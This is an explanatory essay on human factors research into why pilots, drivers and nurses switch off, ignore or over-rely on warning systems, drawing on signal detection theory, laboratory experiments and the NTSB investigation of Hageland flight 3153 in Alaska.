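# Why operators switch off, ignore or over-trust protective automation

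## What protective automation does and the two ways operators go wrong with it

Protective automation is equipment designed to warn a person of a hazard or to intervene against it. Examples are terrain and collision warnings in aircraft, the alarms on a hospital bedside monitor, automatic emergency braking in cars, and a system on some fighter jets that steers the aircraft away from the ground when the pilot does not. An autopilot that holds a course is not protective automation, because it does the operator's ordinary work.

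Some operators switch off or ignore protective automation when it would have helped, and others rely on it for more than it can do. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined both errors for about four decades and still disagree about the causes. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, where regulators require the equipment and investigators examine accidents closely.

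### Systems that warn and systems that act

Terrain warnings are meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), in which the crew of a working aircraft fly it into the ground, water or an obstacle without realising in time. Before 1975 the world's commercial jets had about eight such accidents a year, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval of a Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000). Airlines then fitted the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), which sounds an alarm when, for instance, the aircraft is sinking too fast or the ground is closing too quickly. The accident rate fell sharply, but crashes continued. GPWS relies largely on the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it can warn too late of a steep mountainside ahead.

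Its successor, the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), adds a stored database of terrain and airports. The computer compares the aircraft's position, taken from satellite navigation or another source, with this database and projects the flight path forward. If that path runs too close to the terrain, or if the aircraft is dangerously low on its way to a runway, the system alerts the crew. The alert is either a caution, which requires their immediate attention, or a warning, which requires immediate action.

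The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) interrogates other aircraft's transponders, the radio units that reply with an aircraft's altitude, and calculates how soon each aircraft could come dangerously close. A traffic advisory points out the other aircraft. A resolution advisory instructs the pilot to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed. TCAS I gives only traffic advisories, according to Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, a commentary on the FAA's manual for pilots; TCAS II, the airliner version, gives both. When two aircraft both carry TCAS II, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Version 7.1 of TCAS II replaced the spoken command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", which, according to an FAA booklet from 2011, makes it clearer that the pilot should reduce the vertical rate.

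TAWS and standard TCAS do not move the controls, so their protection depends on the crew's response. FAA guidance reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation lists reasons a crew might hesitate over a resolution advisory, including a conflicting clearance from air traffic control and fear of FAA scrutiny afterwards. Under the guidance, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

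Other systems act without waiting for the operator. Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft at the last moment, flies it clear of the ground and returns control to the pilot. A pilot can reject a warning by doing nothing for a few seconds, but to reject a system that acts on its own, the pilot must switch it off beforehand or override it.

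### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into four categories, including use, misuse and disuse. Use is a neutral term for operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation.

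Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to mean that designers and managers automate a function, and impose it, without due regard for how it affects human performance. The operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. Readers easily misunderstand the term because it suggests an operator mistreating a machine. Abuse can also cause the other two errors. Parasuraman and Riley blame most disuse on false alarms, which they often trace to a threshold set without considering how rare the hazard is. On that account, a pilot who silences such an alarm commits the disuse, but someone else may have made the underlying mistake years earlier.

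Managers can rely too heavily on automation even when their staff doubt it, as a subway collision near Washington on 6 January 1996 shows. The system involved drove the trains, so it was not strictly protective automation. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), a notice issued the previous November barred controllers from letting train operators drive manually except in an emergency. On the night of the accident it snowed, and trains began to slide past station platforms. One controller said that he asked several times to let operators drive manually and that his superintendent refused each time. At about 10:40 p.m. a train under automatic control ran about 470 feet past Shady Grove station and struck a parked train. The moving train's operator died. The NTSB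 concluded that management probably caused the accident by making automatic operation the standard in all weather without understanding the system's limits, not letting staff use their own judgement, and failing to keep standby trains off the arrival track.

Misuse and disuse both imply that the operator chose wrongly, so defining them requires a standard for the right choice. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, bases that standard on rational choice. A rational person relies on an aid when doing so increases gains or reduces losses. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in those cases, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would give a better result.

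The same team produced both errors with nearly the same task. Students saw about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged, with a computer aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment the aid gave its answer before the student did. The students erred on 27% of the slides that the aid got wrong and on 13% of those it got right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted as more misuse than disuse. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a student who relied on the aid exactly as much as its accuracy warranted would also err more often when the aid was wrong.

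The disuse result is harder to dismiss. In this experiment the students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own, and at the end they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons on ten random slides. Even among students who had learned that the aid far outperformed them, 81% chose their own answers. The stakes were tiny, at fifty cents a slide, and the two experiments differ in what they measured as well as in the order of events. Still, similar students with a similar aid made opposite errors, so it is hard to treat either error as a fixed trait of the person.

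### Trust, reliance and compliance

The usual graph of the two errors comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). The horizontal axis shows what the automation can do, and the vertical axis shows how much a person trusts it. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse. Lee and See's examples of overtrust include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let the ship drift off course until it ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned. Their examples of distrust include operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

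An operator can have the right overall level of trust in a system and still misjudge it. Lee and See add that trust can have poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It can also lack specificity, when a person trusts or distrusts a whole system without distinguishing between its functions or between one situation and the next. A pilot whose TAWS has detailed terrain data for one region and poor data for another should trust it less in the second, and should notice when the aircraft crosses between them.

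In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about the equipment shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action only if time, workload and effort allow. Reliance therefore doesn't always match trust. A driver may think highly of her car's collision warning and still turn it off because the beeping wakes the baby. A technician with too many machines to watch may depend on an alarm he distrusts. Lee and See also report a counterintuitive result from an earlier monitoring experiment. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency towards complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. Someone's general readiness to trust automation seems to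 be a poor predictor of whether that person will misuse it.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of behaviour with alarms. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in a narrower sense than Lee and See's, is not checking for oneself while the alarm is silent. A nurse who goes to the bedside because the monitor is sounding complies with it, and one who stays at the desk because it is quiet relies on it. The same nurse can get both wrong in one night, answering slowly after dozens of useless alarms and never looking in on a patient whose monitor is quiet. Representing her on Lee and See's graph would take two points, one for when the alarm sounds and one for when it is silent.

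*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* supports the split between compliance and reliance. In its experiment, 88 people did a flight task while also using a signalling system that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. For some people its errors were mostly false alarms, and for others mostly misses. The false-alarm rate affected only compliance, and the miss rate affected only reliance. Trust helped explain the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence was against it explaining the effect of misses on reliance. Compliance and reliance are probably less separate than these results suggest, since in some other experiments false alarms also made people less willing to rely on the system's silence.

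### False alarms and nuisance alerts

If a terrain warning sounds over flat farmland because the system has the aircraft's position wrong, it is a false alarm on almost anyone's definition, since there is no hazard and the equipment has failed. A nuisance alert comes from equipment that is working as designed, but it is no use to the pilot. For example, a pilot may be flying up a valley in clear daylight, with the ridges in plain view, at a normal height for the route. The warning sounds because the mountain is within the programmed distance, and it will sound again on the next trip.

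The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, and a nuisance alert as one from a system that is "functioning as designed" but whose alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances. Other sources use the terms differently. The FAA's terrain guidance of 2000 defined a nuisance alert as the product of a badly set threshold, which leaves no name for the valley alert if the threshold is sensible for most flying. For cars, Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, treated false alarms as random activations that correspond to no threat. Many laboratory researchers count every alert without a hazard as a false alarm, whatever its cause. Because of these differences, an engineer can be right to report hardly any false alarms from a unit even when its pilots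 are right that it goes off all the time for nothing.

False alarms and nuisance alerts also need different remedies. A false alarm calls for a better sensor or better software. A nuisance alert calls for changing the threshold, changing how people fly, or letting the crew inhibit the alert, which means suppressing it with a switch while the system stays installed and powered. Under the US certification rule for airliners (FAA, 2022), designers must prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts from appearing, and must provide a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert that stems from a fault and interferes with safe flying. The 2010 guidance also recommends a manual inhibit for alerts that a crew can expect from a particular operation, provided that a clear indication stays on for as long as the inhibit does. It does not accept pulling circuit breakers as the main way to silence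 a false alert. Whether using an inhibit switch counts as disuse therefore depends on whether the alert would have helped, which the pilot may have no way of knowing at the time.

According to the FAA, frequent false or nuisance alerts add to a crew's workload, lower its confidence in the system and may lead it to ignore a real alert. This cry-wolf effect may also spread from one alarm to another. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, raises the possibility that frequent false conflict alerts could lead controllers to disregard system alerts more generally if the conflict alerts share a sound with other alarms.

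The distinction matters because a nuisance alert can sound exactly like a real one. The pilot in the valley doesn't need the warning in sunshine, but needs the same warning when cloud covers the ridge. Critics of the equipment will point to the many sunny days when the warning was unnecessary, while an accident investigator will point to the cloudy day when it was needed.

### Four explanations and where they part

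Four explanations compete to account for the two errors:

- False alarms: real hazards are so rare that most alerts prove empty, and people who stop responding are reacting reasonably to the odds.
- Working conditions: the routes, weather, rules, schedules and workload under which people use a system can leave them little practical choice but to silence it.
- Professional culture: the norms and self-image of a trade decide whether its members see automatic protection as a help or as an insult to their skill.
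- Reliable automation: equipment that nearly always works gives people little reason to keep checking, so over-reliance grows as the equipment improves.

These explanations can all be true, and a single accident may fit two or three of them. They differ on whether frequent false alarms are enough to make people stop responding, or whether something about the job or the trade must also be present. They also differ on whether protection leads people to watch less or take more risk. If it does, some of the safety gained from a better system is lost. Counting can partly establish how often crews disobey terrain and collision warnings and how much harm results, but the answer depends on which alerts one counts as useless. The practical dispute is over whether operators should be able to switch protection off or overrule it. A pilot has good reason to want a switch that silences useless alerts,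 but the same switch would let a pilot refuse help out of pride.

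## The view that false alarms make ignoring warnings reasonable

If 99 of the last 100 terrain warnings were wrong, the next one probably will be too. A pilot who gives it little weight is treating it like any other unreliable instrument, and he also has an aircraft to fly. On this view, much disuse is reasonable and doesn't require laziness, pride or poor training. Operators learn how often an alarm is right, respond accordingly, and would respond more readily to a better alarm. The psychologist Robert Sorkin raised the problem in the title of a 1988 paper, *Why are people turning off our alarms?*, which Acoustics Today (2019) lists in an account of his work on hearing and detection. By writing "our", Sorkin addresses the question to the people who build alarms, who on this view are mostly at fault.

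### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

The argument rests on signal detection theory, which describes any task of telling a signal from background noise. An alarm system measures something, such as how close an aircraft's projected path comes to the ground, and sounds when the measurement crosses a threshold. An alert is a hit if the situation is dangerous and a false alarm if it is safe, so nuisance alerts count as false alarms. Silence is a miss if the situation is dangerous and a correct rejection if it is safe.

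Measurements from dangerous and safe situations overlap. An aircraft descending towards a ridge produces much the same data whether its pilot is about to turn or hasn't seen the ridge. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more dangers but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed dangers and false alarms at once requires a more sensitive system, with better sensors and software that reduce the overlap.

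Designers who fear a miss set the alarm threshold low, which Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk describe as common practice in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. They have reason to, since a missed crash brings an investigation and a needless alert brings at most a complaint. A low threshold also allows earlier warnings, which give a driver longer to react, as Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings. But an earlier warning is also more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor may have misread the scene or the danger may pass by itself.

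Rare hazards make the problem much worse. Suppose that 1 situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 99% of the dangerous situations and fires wrongly in 1% of the safe ones. That is an excellent detector. Over a million situations it produces these results:

| | Dangerous situations (100) | Safe situations (999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 hits | 9,999 false alarms |
| Silence | 1 miss | 989,901 correct rejections |

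Of the 10,098 alerts, 99 are real, or about 1 in 102. Researchers call this share the alarm's positive predictive value. It is low because safe situations far outnumber dangerous ones, so false alarms in just 1% of them add up to 9,999. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

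How often this detector's alerts are right depends on how common danger is where it is used. If 1 situation in 100 were dangerous, half of its alerts would be real. A buyer who knows only the hit rate and the false-alarm rate therefore can't tell how often the alerts will be right on a particular route.

Operators mostly learn this share from their own experience, which is a small sample. After fifty alerts from the detector in the example, a pilot has about a 61% chance of never having had a real one. A pilot in that position would judge the alarm worthless from his own flights, although across the fleet it catches 99 of every 100 dangers.

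### When responding pays

A low chance that an alert is real doesn't by itself make ignoring it reasonable, because a needless response and a miss may have very different consequences. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, Cf the loss from a needless response and Cm the loss from a miss. Assume for simplicity that responding to a real alert always prevents the harm and that ignoring one never does.

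An operator who responds loses Cf if the alert is false, so the expected cost of responding is (1 − p)Cf. An operator who ignores the alert loses Cm if it is real, so the expected cost of ignoring it is pCm. Responding is the cheaper choice when pCm > (1 − p)Cf, which rearranges to:

p > Cf/(Cf + Cm)

If a miss is as bad as a needless response, responding is worthwhile only when the alert is more likely than not to be real. In the worked example, the probability p that an alert is real is just under 0.01, so responding is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 101 times as bad as a needless response.

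A crash usually passes that test by a wide margin. Suppose, for illustration, that a needless climb costs an airline $1,000 in fuel and delay. Responding is then worthwhile whenever ignoring a real warning would cost more than about $101,000, and losing a full airliner would cost far more than that. If the loss came to $100 million, the crew should respond even if only 1 alert in 100,000 were real. The argument from false alarms is right about the odds, but even when 99% of terrain warnings are false, it justifies ignoring them much less than it seems to.

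Operators can reply that the p in the rule is the chance that this particular alert is real, given everything they know, and that a pilot who can see the ridge has information the computer lacks. In clear air p might be a thousand times lower than the system's average, which would put it at about the airliner's cut-off of 1 in 100,000. But a pilot's confidence lowers p only to the extent that the confidence is reliable, and crews in CFIT accidents often believed they knew where the ground was.

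Responding to a false alarm can also do more harm than it appears to. Braking hard for no reason may cause a rear-end collision, and a nurse who goes to one bedside leaves the others. Many alarms also warn of something much milder than a crash. When a hospital monitor sounds because a sensor may have come loose, missing the alarm isn't obviously a hundred times worse than making an unnecessary trip to the bedside.

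Operators can often check an alert before deciding whether to respond. If the check shows whether the alert is true, it is better than ignoring the alert when its cost, Cc, is less than the expected cost of a miss, pCm. It is better than responding immediately when Cc is less than the expected cost of a needless response, (1 − p)Cf. A quick check is therefore usually the best choice when an alarm is mostly false but guards against something terrible, unless checking would use up the time left for escape, as it may after a TAWS warning.

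### What people do with unreliable alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect in people who were expecting an electric shock. Three successive warnings, A, B and C, preceded the shock, and participants could take protective action at any point during those three minutes. Most of those who acted did so as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz used this pattern to design a further experiment, in which he tried to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour. The distinction matters when applying the work to operators, because a person can stop fearing an alarm and still follow the procedure.

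Later experimenters gave people other work to do, so that responding to an alarm took effort away from it. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 undergraduates perform a demanding coordination task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the proportion of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to all of them or none.

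Psychologists call the majority's strategy probability matching. The students were clearly using evidence about the alarm, but most of them used it poorly. Under the cost rule, an operator who can't tell one alert from another should respond to all of them or to none, depending on which side of the cut-off p falls. If alarms are true 75% of the time and both mistakes are equally bad, responding to every alarm gives the right decision 75% of the time. Responding to a random 75% of them gives the right decision only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe a general human tendency to spread choices like this, even when it lowers the total reward.

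*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people. In a simulated chemical plant, participants ordered supplies by mental arithmetic while an automatic system inspected containers of the finished product. The system always caught 80% of the faulty containers and gave false alarms for 40% of the good ones. The experimenters changed only how common the faults were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. They told participants these figures after a practice session. A right decision about a container gained as many points as a wrong one lost, so the rational cut-off for acting on an alarm was a 50% chance that it was true.

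When 56 students could not check whether alarms were true, those with the least reliable alarms ended up responding to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all. The averages resembled probability matching, but individual students varied considerably. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Manzey and colleagues call ignoring the alarms rational here, though not from the point of view of safety.

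The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when another 80 students could check each container, which took about eight seconds. They checked nearly every alarm even when nine in ten were false, and in that group 98% of the decisions about alarms were correct. But checking reduced their other work. Students whose alarms were true half the time or less completed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 in the experiment without checks. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference. Adding a third task had a larger effect. Participants whose alarms were 10% true then ignored most of them, and three of those twelve ignored over 90%.

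These results largely support the false-alarm view. People with the same detector behaved quite differently when the base rate changed, as the theory predicts. But people who could easily check the alarms, and had time to do so, paid careful attention to equally unreliable ones. A high false-alarm rate led to widespread disregard only where checking was impossible or the workload was heavy.

In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey reported on what appear to be the same 56 students who had no means of checking the alarms. Students who believed the alarms were more reliable tended to respond to them more often (a correlation of 0.65), and stated trust did not explain the link. Trust was lowest for alarms that were true half the time, and higher for alarms that were nearly always false. The students may have understood "trust"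 to mean predictability, in which case an alarm that is reliably wrong would rate quite highly. The experiment on compliance and reliance with a flight task did find that trust played a role in compliance, so the matter isn't settled. Still, an operator may ignore an alarm without particularly distrusting it.

### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

A low alarm threshold makes sense if misses do more harm than false alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how each kind of error affects the system's user. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge went out of range, which counted as a failure. One group had no automated aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave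 32 false alarms in the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

False alarms hurt performance more than missed failures did. Students with the perfect aid took 0.42 seconds on average to respond to a failure, those with no aid 0.82 seconds, those with the aid that missed failures 0.88 seconds, and those with the aid that gave false alarms 1.91 seconds. The false-alarm group was also worse than the unaided group at telling failures from normal readings, even though its aid detected every failure. Students in this group agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were probably slower because they double-checked the alarms rather than ignoring them outright.

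False alarms also worsened performance while the aid was silent. In this experiment, silence from the false-alarm-prone aid always meant that nothing was wrong, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge and attended to the joystick. But their tracking before any alert was clearly worse than that of the group with the perfect aid. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as fast as those with the perfect one. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance. Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms reduced reliance in their own data, although they hadn't designed their experiments to detect this effect.

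The comparison is somewhat biased against false alarms, because the group that received them heard 72 alerts in 80 trials and the miss-prone group heard eight. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that so many interruptions may themselves have drawn attention away from the joystick. The students could also see the gauge, and they caught about 95% of the failures that the aid missed. This is a bigger problem for anyone setting a threshold, because a crew in cloud can't see the mountain that a terrain system has missed, so misses would do far more harm there than in this laboratory.

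### Alarms that are wrong for a reason

Drivers can respond differently to two warning systems with the same share of true alarms, as Lees and Lee found with 64 drivers in a simulator. For one group of 16, a collision warning sounded at five real hazards and at 12 random moments. For another 16, it sounded at the same five hazards and at 12 routine events, such as a vehicle parking, that a driver could recognise as the cause of the alarm. In both groups, 29% of the alarms were for real hazards. The random alarms reduced trust and compliance, while the understandable ones encouraged both at later events.

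The false-alarm view can accommodate this result. A driver who sees why the warning sounded learns that the sensor works, and so has reason to take the next warning seriously, especially when no cause is in sight. But this explanation abandons the simple version of the view, in which people count true and false alarms and respond to the totals. It also makes it less obvious that nuisance alerts alone would lead pilots in Alaska to inhibit their terrain warnings, since those pilots usually know which mountain triggered the alert.

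Some disuse doesn't look like a sensible response to evidence. Wiczorek and Meyer write in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback* that operators often rely on alarms so little that person and alarm together detect hazards less well than the alarm would alone. They consider overconfidence a possible cause. It could also explain why the students kept their own answers about the camouflaged soldier after learning that the aid was far better. A weakness of all these experiments is that participants lost only a few points or a little money when they made a mistake. Field tests are needed to establish whether working controllers and nurses respond to false alarms in the same way.

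### Thresholds, graded alerts and orders

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. If the readings from safe and dangerous situations in the worked example form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold strict enough to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would also cut the hit rate from 99% to about 82%. Around 45% of alerts would then be real, up from 1%. Over a million situations, there would be about 9,900 fewer false alarms and 16 or 17 more misses, or one extra miss for about every 600 false alarms avoided.

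If operators obeyed every alert, accepting more misses to reduce false alarms would be a terrible choice wherever a miss meant a crash. It looks better once operators start ignoring alerts. If crews respond to every alert from the stricter system, crews with the more sensitive system would have to respond to at least 83% of theirs to avoid as many accidents. A crew that has heard a hundred false warnings for each real one may not manage that. A 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, summarised by Dzindolet and colleagues, concluded more generally that the threshold that gives the best performance from the machine alone doesn't always give the best performance from the machine and its operator together. The developers of Auto GCAS applied a similar lesson when they made it a design requirement that nuisance activations be rare.

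Graded alerts are meant to avoid choosing between a low threshold and a high one. One kind, the likelihood alarm, has several levels that show how probable the hazard is. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms with people who had two tasks, tracking and judging whether a display of four numbers was signal or no signal. They found that the alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load. TAWS already has two grades, caution and warning, though they mark urgency more than probability.

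Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested 44 students on the simulated chemical plant, using systems with one, two or three grades of alert. Each system gave 68 alerts in 100 trials, of which about 43% were true, and the students couldn't check whether an alert was true. With one grade, they responded on average to 38 of the 68 alerts. With two grades, they responded to all 16 red alerts (88% true) and 12 of the 52 yellow ones (29% true). With three grades, they responded to all 16 red alerts, 12 of the 18 amber ones (50% true) and 1 of the 34 yellow ones (18% true).

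The graded systems reduced wrong decisions, but Wiczorek and colleagues traced the improvement to fewer needless repairs and found no significant reduction in misses. That is worrying because students with two grades ignored 40 yellow alerts, and since 29% of yellow alerts were real, about 12 of those would have been real. Grading moved the cry-wolf effect to the lower level, where ignoring an alert is more often right, but did not remove it. Wiczorek and colleagues also note that people with three grades seemed to treat yellow as if it were green. If so, a plain alarm with a higher threshold might have done just as well.

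Another proposal is to tell operators how reliable the alarm is. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the cry-wolf effect. This should work well for an alarm that is more reliable than operators believe. For the detector in the worked example, the true figure is 1 in 102, and a pilot who is told this without the cost rule may well decide to respond less.

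Manzey and colleagues would go further and take the decision away from the operator in some cases. When nobody can check the alerts and more than half are true, they suggest automating the response, since people respond to nearly all such alerts anyway. When most alerts are false but a miss would be far worse than a needless response, as in aircraft and power plants, they recommend requiring operators to respond every time. They give the example of TCAS, for which airlines usually have such a rule.

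## The view that working conditions force the choice: terrain warnings in Alaska

Requiring crews to respond to every alert works only if they can do so and still continue the flight, which wasn't possible on many commercial flights in Alaska. The rules allowed small passenger aircraft to fly by sight as low as 500 feet above the ground in daylight, but the required terrain warning system began alerting below 700 feet. A pilot cruising legally at 600 feet in clear air could put up with a voice repeating "pull up", silence it with a switch, or climb, perhaps into cloud.

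The working-conditions view agrees with the false-alarm view that useless alerts drive people to silence them, but attributes the problem to working conditions rather than to the alarm itself. Terrain warning equipment rarely gives airliner crews useless alerts, because they stay far above the ground until they approach an airport. It became unusable in Alaska because pilots there flew low, and weather, missing ground equipment and customers' demands strongly influenced how low they flew. If this explanation is right, replacing the pilots would change little.

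### Hageland flight 3153

The best-documented case is the crash of Ravn Connect flight 3153 on 2 October 2016 (NTSB, *Collision with Terrain, Hageland Aviation Services, Inc., dba Ravn Connect Flight 3153*, 2018). The operator, Hageland Aviation Services, flew passengers and cargo to remote villages. That morning a captain with about 6,500 hours of flying and a co-pilot with about 270 set out to fly five legs in a Cessna 208B, a single-engine turboprop.

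Hageland's operations centre suggested that the crew fly under instrument rules because there was rain near Quinhagak, one of the stops. Under those rules, crews follow routes and altitudes that keep them clear of terrain, so they don't need to see the ground. The captain replied that the weather was good enough for visual flight, and the centre agreed.

The crew flew the second leg, from Togiak to Quinhagak, at 4,500 feet. On the third leg they headed back over the same terrain with one passenger, at about 1,000 feet above sea level and 500 to 700 feet above the ground. A tracking device transmitted their position every six minutes. The last report, at 11:53, showed them 19 nautical miles from Togiak at 1,043 feet. About four minutes later the aircraft struck a ridge at 2,300 feet, about 200 feet below the top, and all three people on board died.

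A second Hageland crew had left Quinhagak two minutes after the first, on a similar route. Seeing fog in the valley and shifting cloud ahead, they turned south over lower ground and landed safely. A similar detour would have added less than five minutes to the first crew's flight. The second aircraft's safety pilot, who was supervising a captain with few hours in that type of aircraft, later testified that they had inhibited their terrain alerts while flying at around 700 feet. She couldn't recall when they had switched them back on.

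The crash destroyed the warning unit's memory and the aircraft carried no flight recorder, so Honeywell, the unit's manufacturer, simulated the flight from the three known positions. During the cruise, the simulated system issued "pull up" alerts almost continuously. For the final stretch, Honeywell assumed that the aircraft had climbed to 2,300 feet and levelled off three nautical miles before the ridge. On that assumption, a caution began 46 seconds before impact and a warning 36 seconds before. A climb of about 330 feet a minute from the first warning, which is gentle for a Cessna 208B, would have brought the aircraft level with the ridge top. The NTSB judged that the alerts would have given the pilot enough time to escape, and that seems right.

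Investigators found the inhibit switch in the position that leaves the alerts on, but the impact had torn off its faceplate and button and may have moved the switch. The NTSB concluded that the crew had probably inhibited the alerts for most or all of the flight, because Hageland pilots did so routinely and the crew would otherwise have heard continuous warnings. That inference is strong for the cruise but weaker for the last four minutes, when the crew could have turned the alerts back on as they climbed. If they did, though, it is hard to explain why two pilots would have let a warning sound for half a minute without starting an escape maneuver.

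### How a silenced warning stays silent

The manufacturer provided the inhibit switch mainly for landing at airfields missing from the system's database, and told pilots in its guide not to use the switch in normal flight. Hageland had no written policy, but in practice it let pilots silence the alerts when they could see that they would clear the ground. On its own, that practice is reasonable, since a pilot who can see the hills doesn't need the warning.

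One press of Hageland's switch put the whole terrain computer on standby until somebody pressed it again. This silenced both the forward-looking function and the older GPWS functions, even though Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell thought the nuisance alerts came only from the forward-looking function, according to *Meeting of Special Committee 231* (2019), the minutes of a group that writes TAWS standards for RTCA, an aviation standards body.

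Restoring the alerts then depended on prospective memory, or remembering to do something later. People are bad at this when they are busy or interrupted, or when nothing prompts them at the right moment. The NTSB cites research finding such lapses common among pilots. Hageland's procedures supplied no prompt. One of its check pilots said that she restored the alerts while running the descent checklist, although the checklist didn't mention them. Another pilot, who used the switch at airfields missing from the database, restored them after landing.

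The check pilot also thought she might once have boarded an aircraft and found the alerts already inhibited. A pilot in that position has no earlier plan to turn them back on to remember, because someone else pressed the switch. The manufacturer recommended a self-test before every flight, which includes checking the switch, but Hageland's crews ran it only before the first flight of the day, and the crash happened on the third.

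A white lamp stayed lit while the alerts were off. Hageland's chief pilot called it "very, very difficult to ignore", and the check pilot agreed that it was very bright. The NTSB suspected that pilots who often used the switch would come to see the lamp as another nuisance and stop looking at it. If a lamp is lit on most flights, pilots can't use it to distinguish an unusual flight from an ordinary one, however bright it is. RTCA's minutes record that some Alaskan aircraft had no lamp, so the position of a toggle switch was the only sign that the alerts were off.

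When the weather closes in, the pilot looks for a gap, weighs turning back and watches the ground come in and out of view. This work tends to crowd out the intention she formed half an hour earlier to turn the alerts back on. She silenced them because she could see the terrain, and they are still off when she no longer can. She has heard no alerts all morning, so the silence doesn't remind her that they are off.

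Flight 3153 had one other source of terrain information, a moving map that could colour nearby high ground red and flash a small advisory flag. Hageland's pilots typically chose the map page that also showed other aircraft, where dangerous terrain appeared only in a corner thumbnail that a pilot had to think to look at.

Leaving the alerts on throughout would hardly have solved the problem, because after some twenty minutes of "pull up", the crew would have learned very little from hearing it again shortly before the ridge. They needed the alerts off in the cruise and on again before the climb, but with this equipment they had to rely entirely on memory to switch them back on.

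### Whether the pilots had a choice

At the NTSB's meeting in April 2018, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said "I don't think these pilots really had a choice", since the alerts would have been a terrible distraction to anyone cruising so low (Associated Press report in Infotel, 2018). In *Opening Statement*, he also said the equipment had met "an operational reality that rendered it ineffective".

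His remark applies only to a pilot who was going to cruise at 600 feet. That pilot had little practical choice about the switch, but whether the pilot had to cruise at 600 feet is a separate question.

Hageland's chief pilot told the investigators' hearing that pilots often had to fly low because cloud left no room to fly by sight above 500 to 700 feet. She called flying at that height "safe, legal and best practice". Hundreds of other operators used the same minimum altitude, so if Hageland alone raised its own, the industry's equipment would still not match its rules. Most flights could not switch to instrument rules, because more than two-thirds of the company's destinations lacked the weather reporting or radio coverage that those rules require. Instrument flight can also mean flying through cloud where ice forms on the wings. After the crash, Hageland tried to require instrument flight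 wherever the crew and aircraft were capable, but one pilot recalled that the policy lasted about two weeks.

This argument is a good defence of low flying in general, but a weaker one of flight 3153. The route from Quinhagak to Togiak supported instrument flight, although crews found it hard to get clearances promptly. The two pilots had crossed the same mountains at 4,500 feet earlier that morning. The NTSB noted that Hageland could not change the alerting threshold but could set its own minimum altitude. The FAA could exempt carriers from the TAWS rule, but as of February 2018 none had applied.

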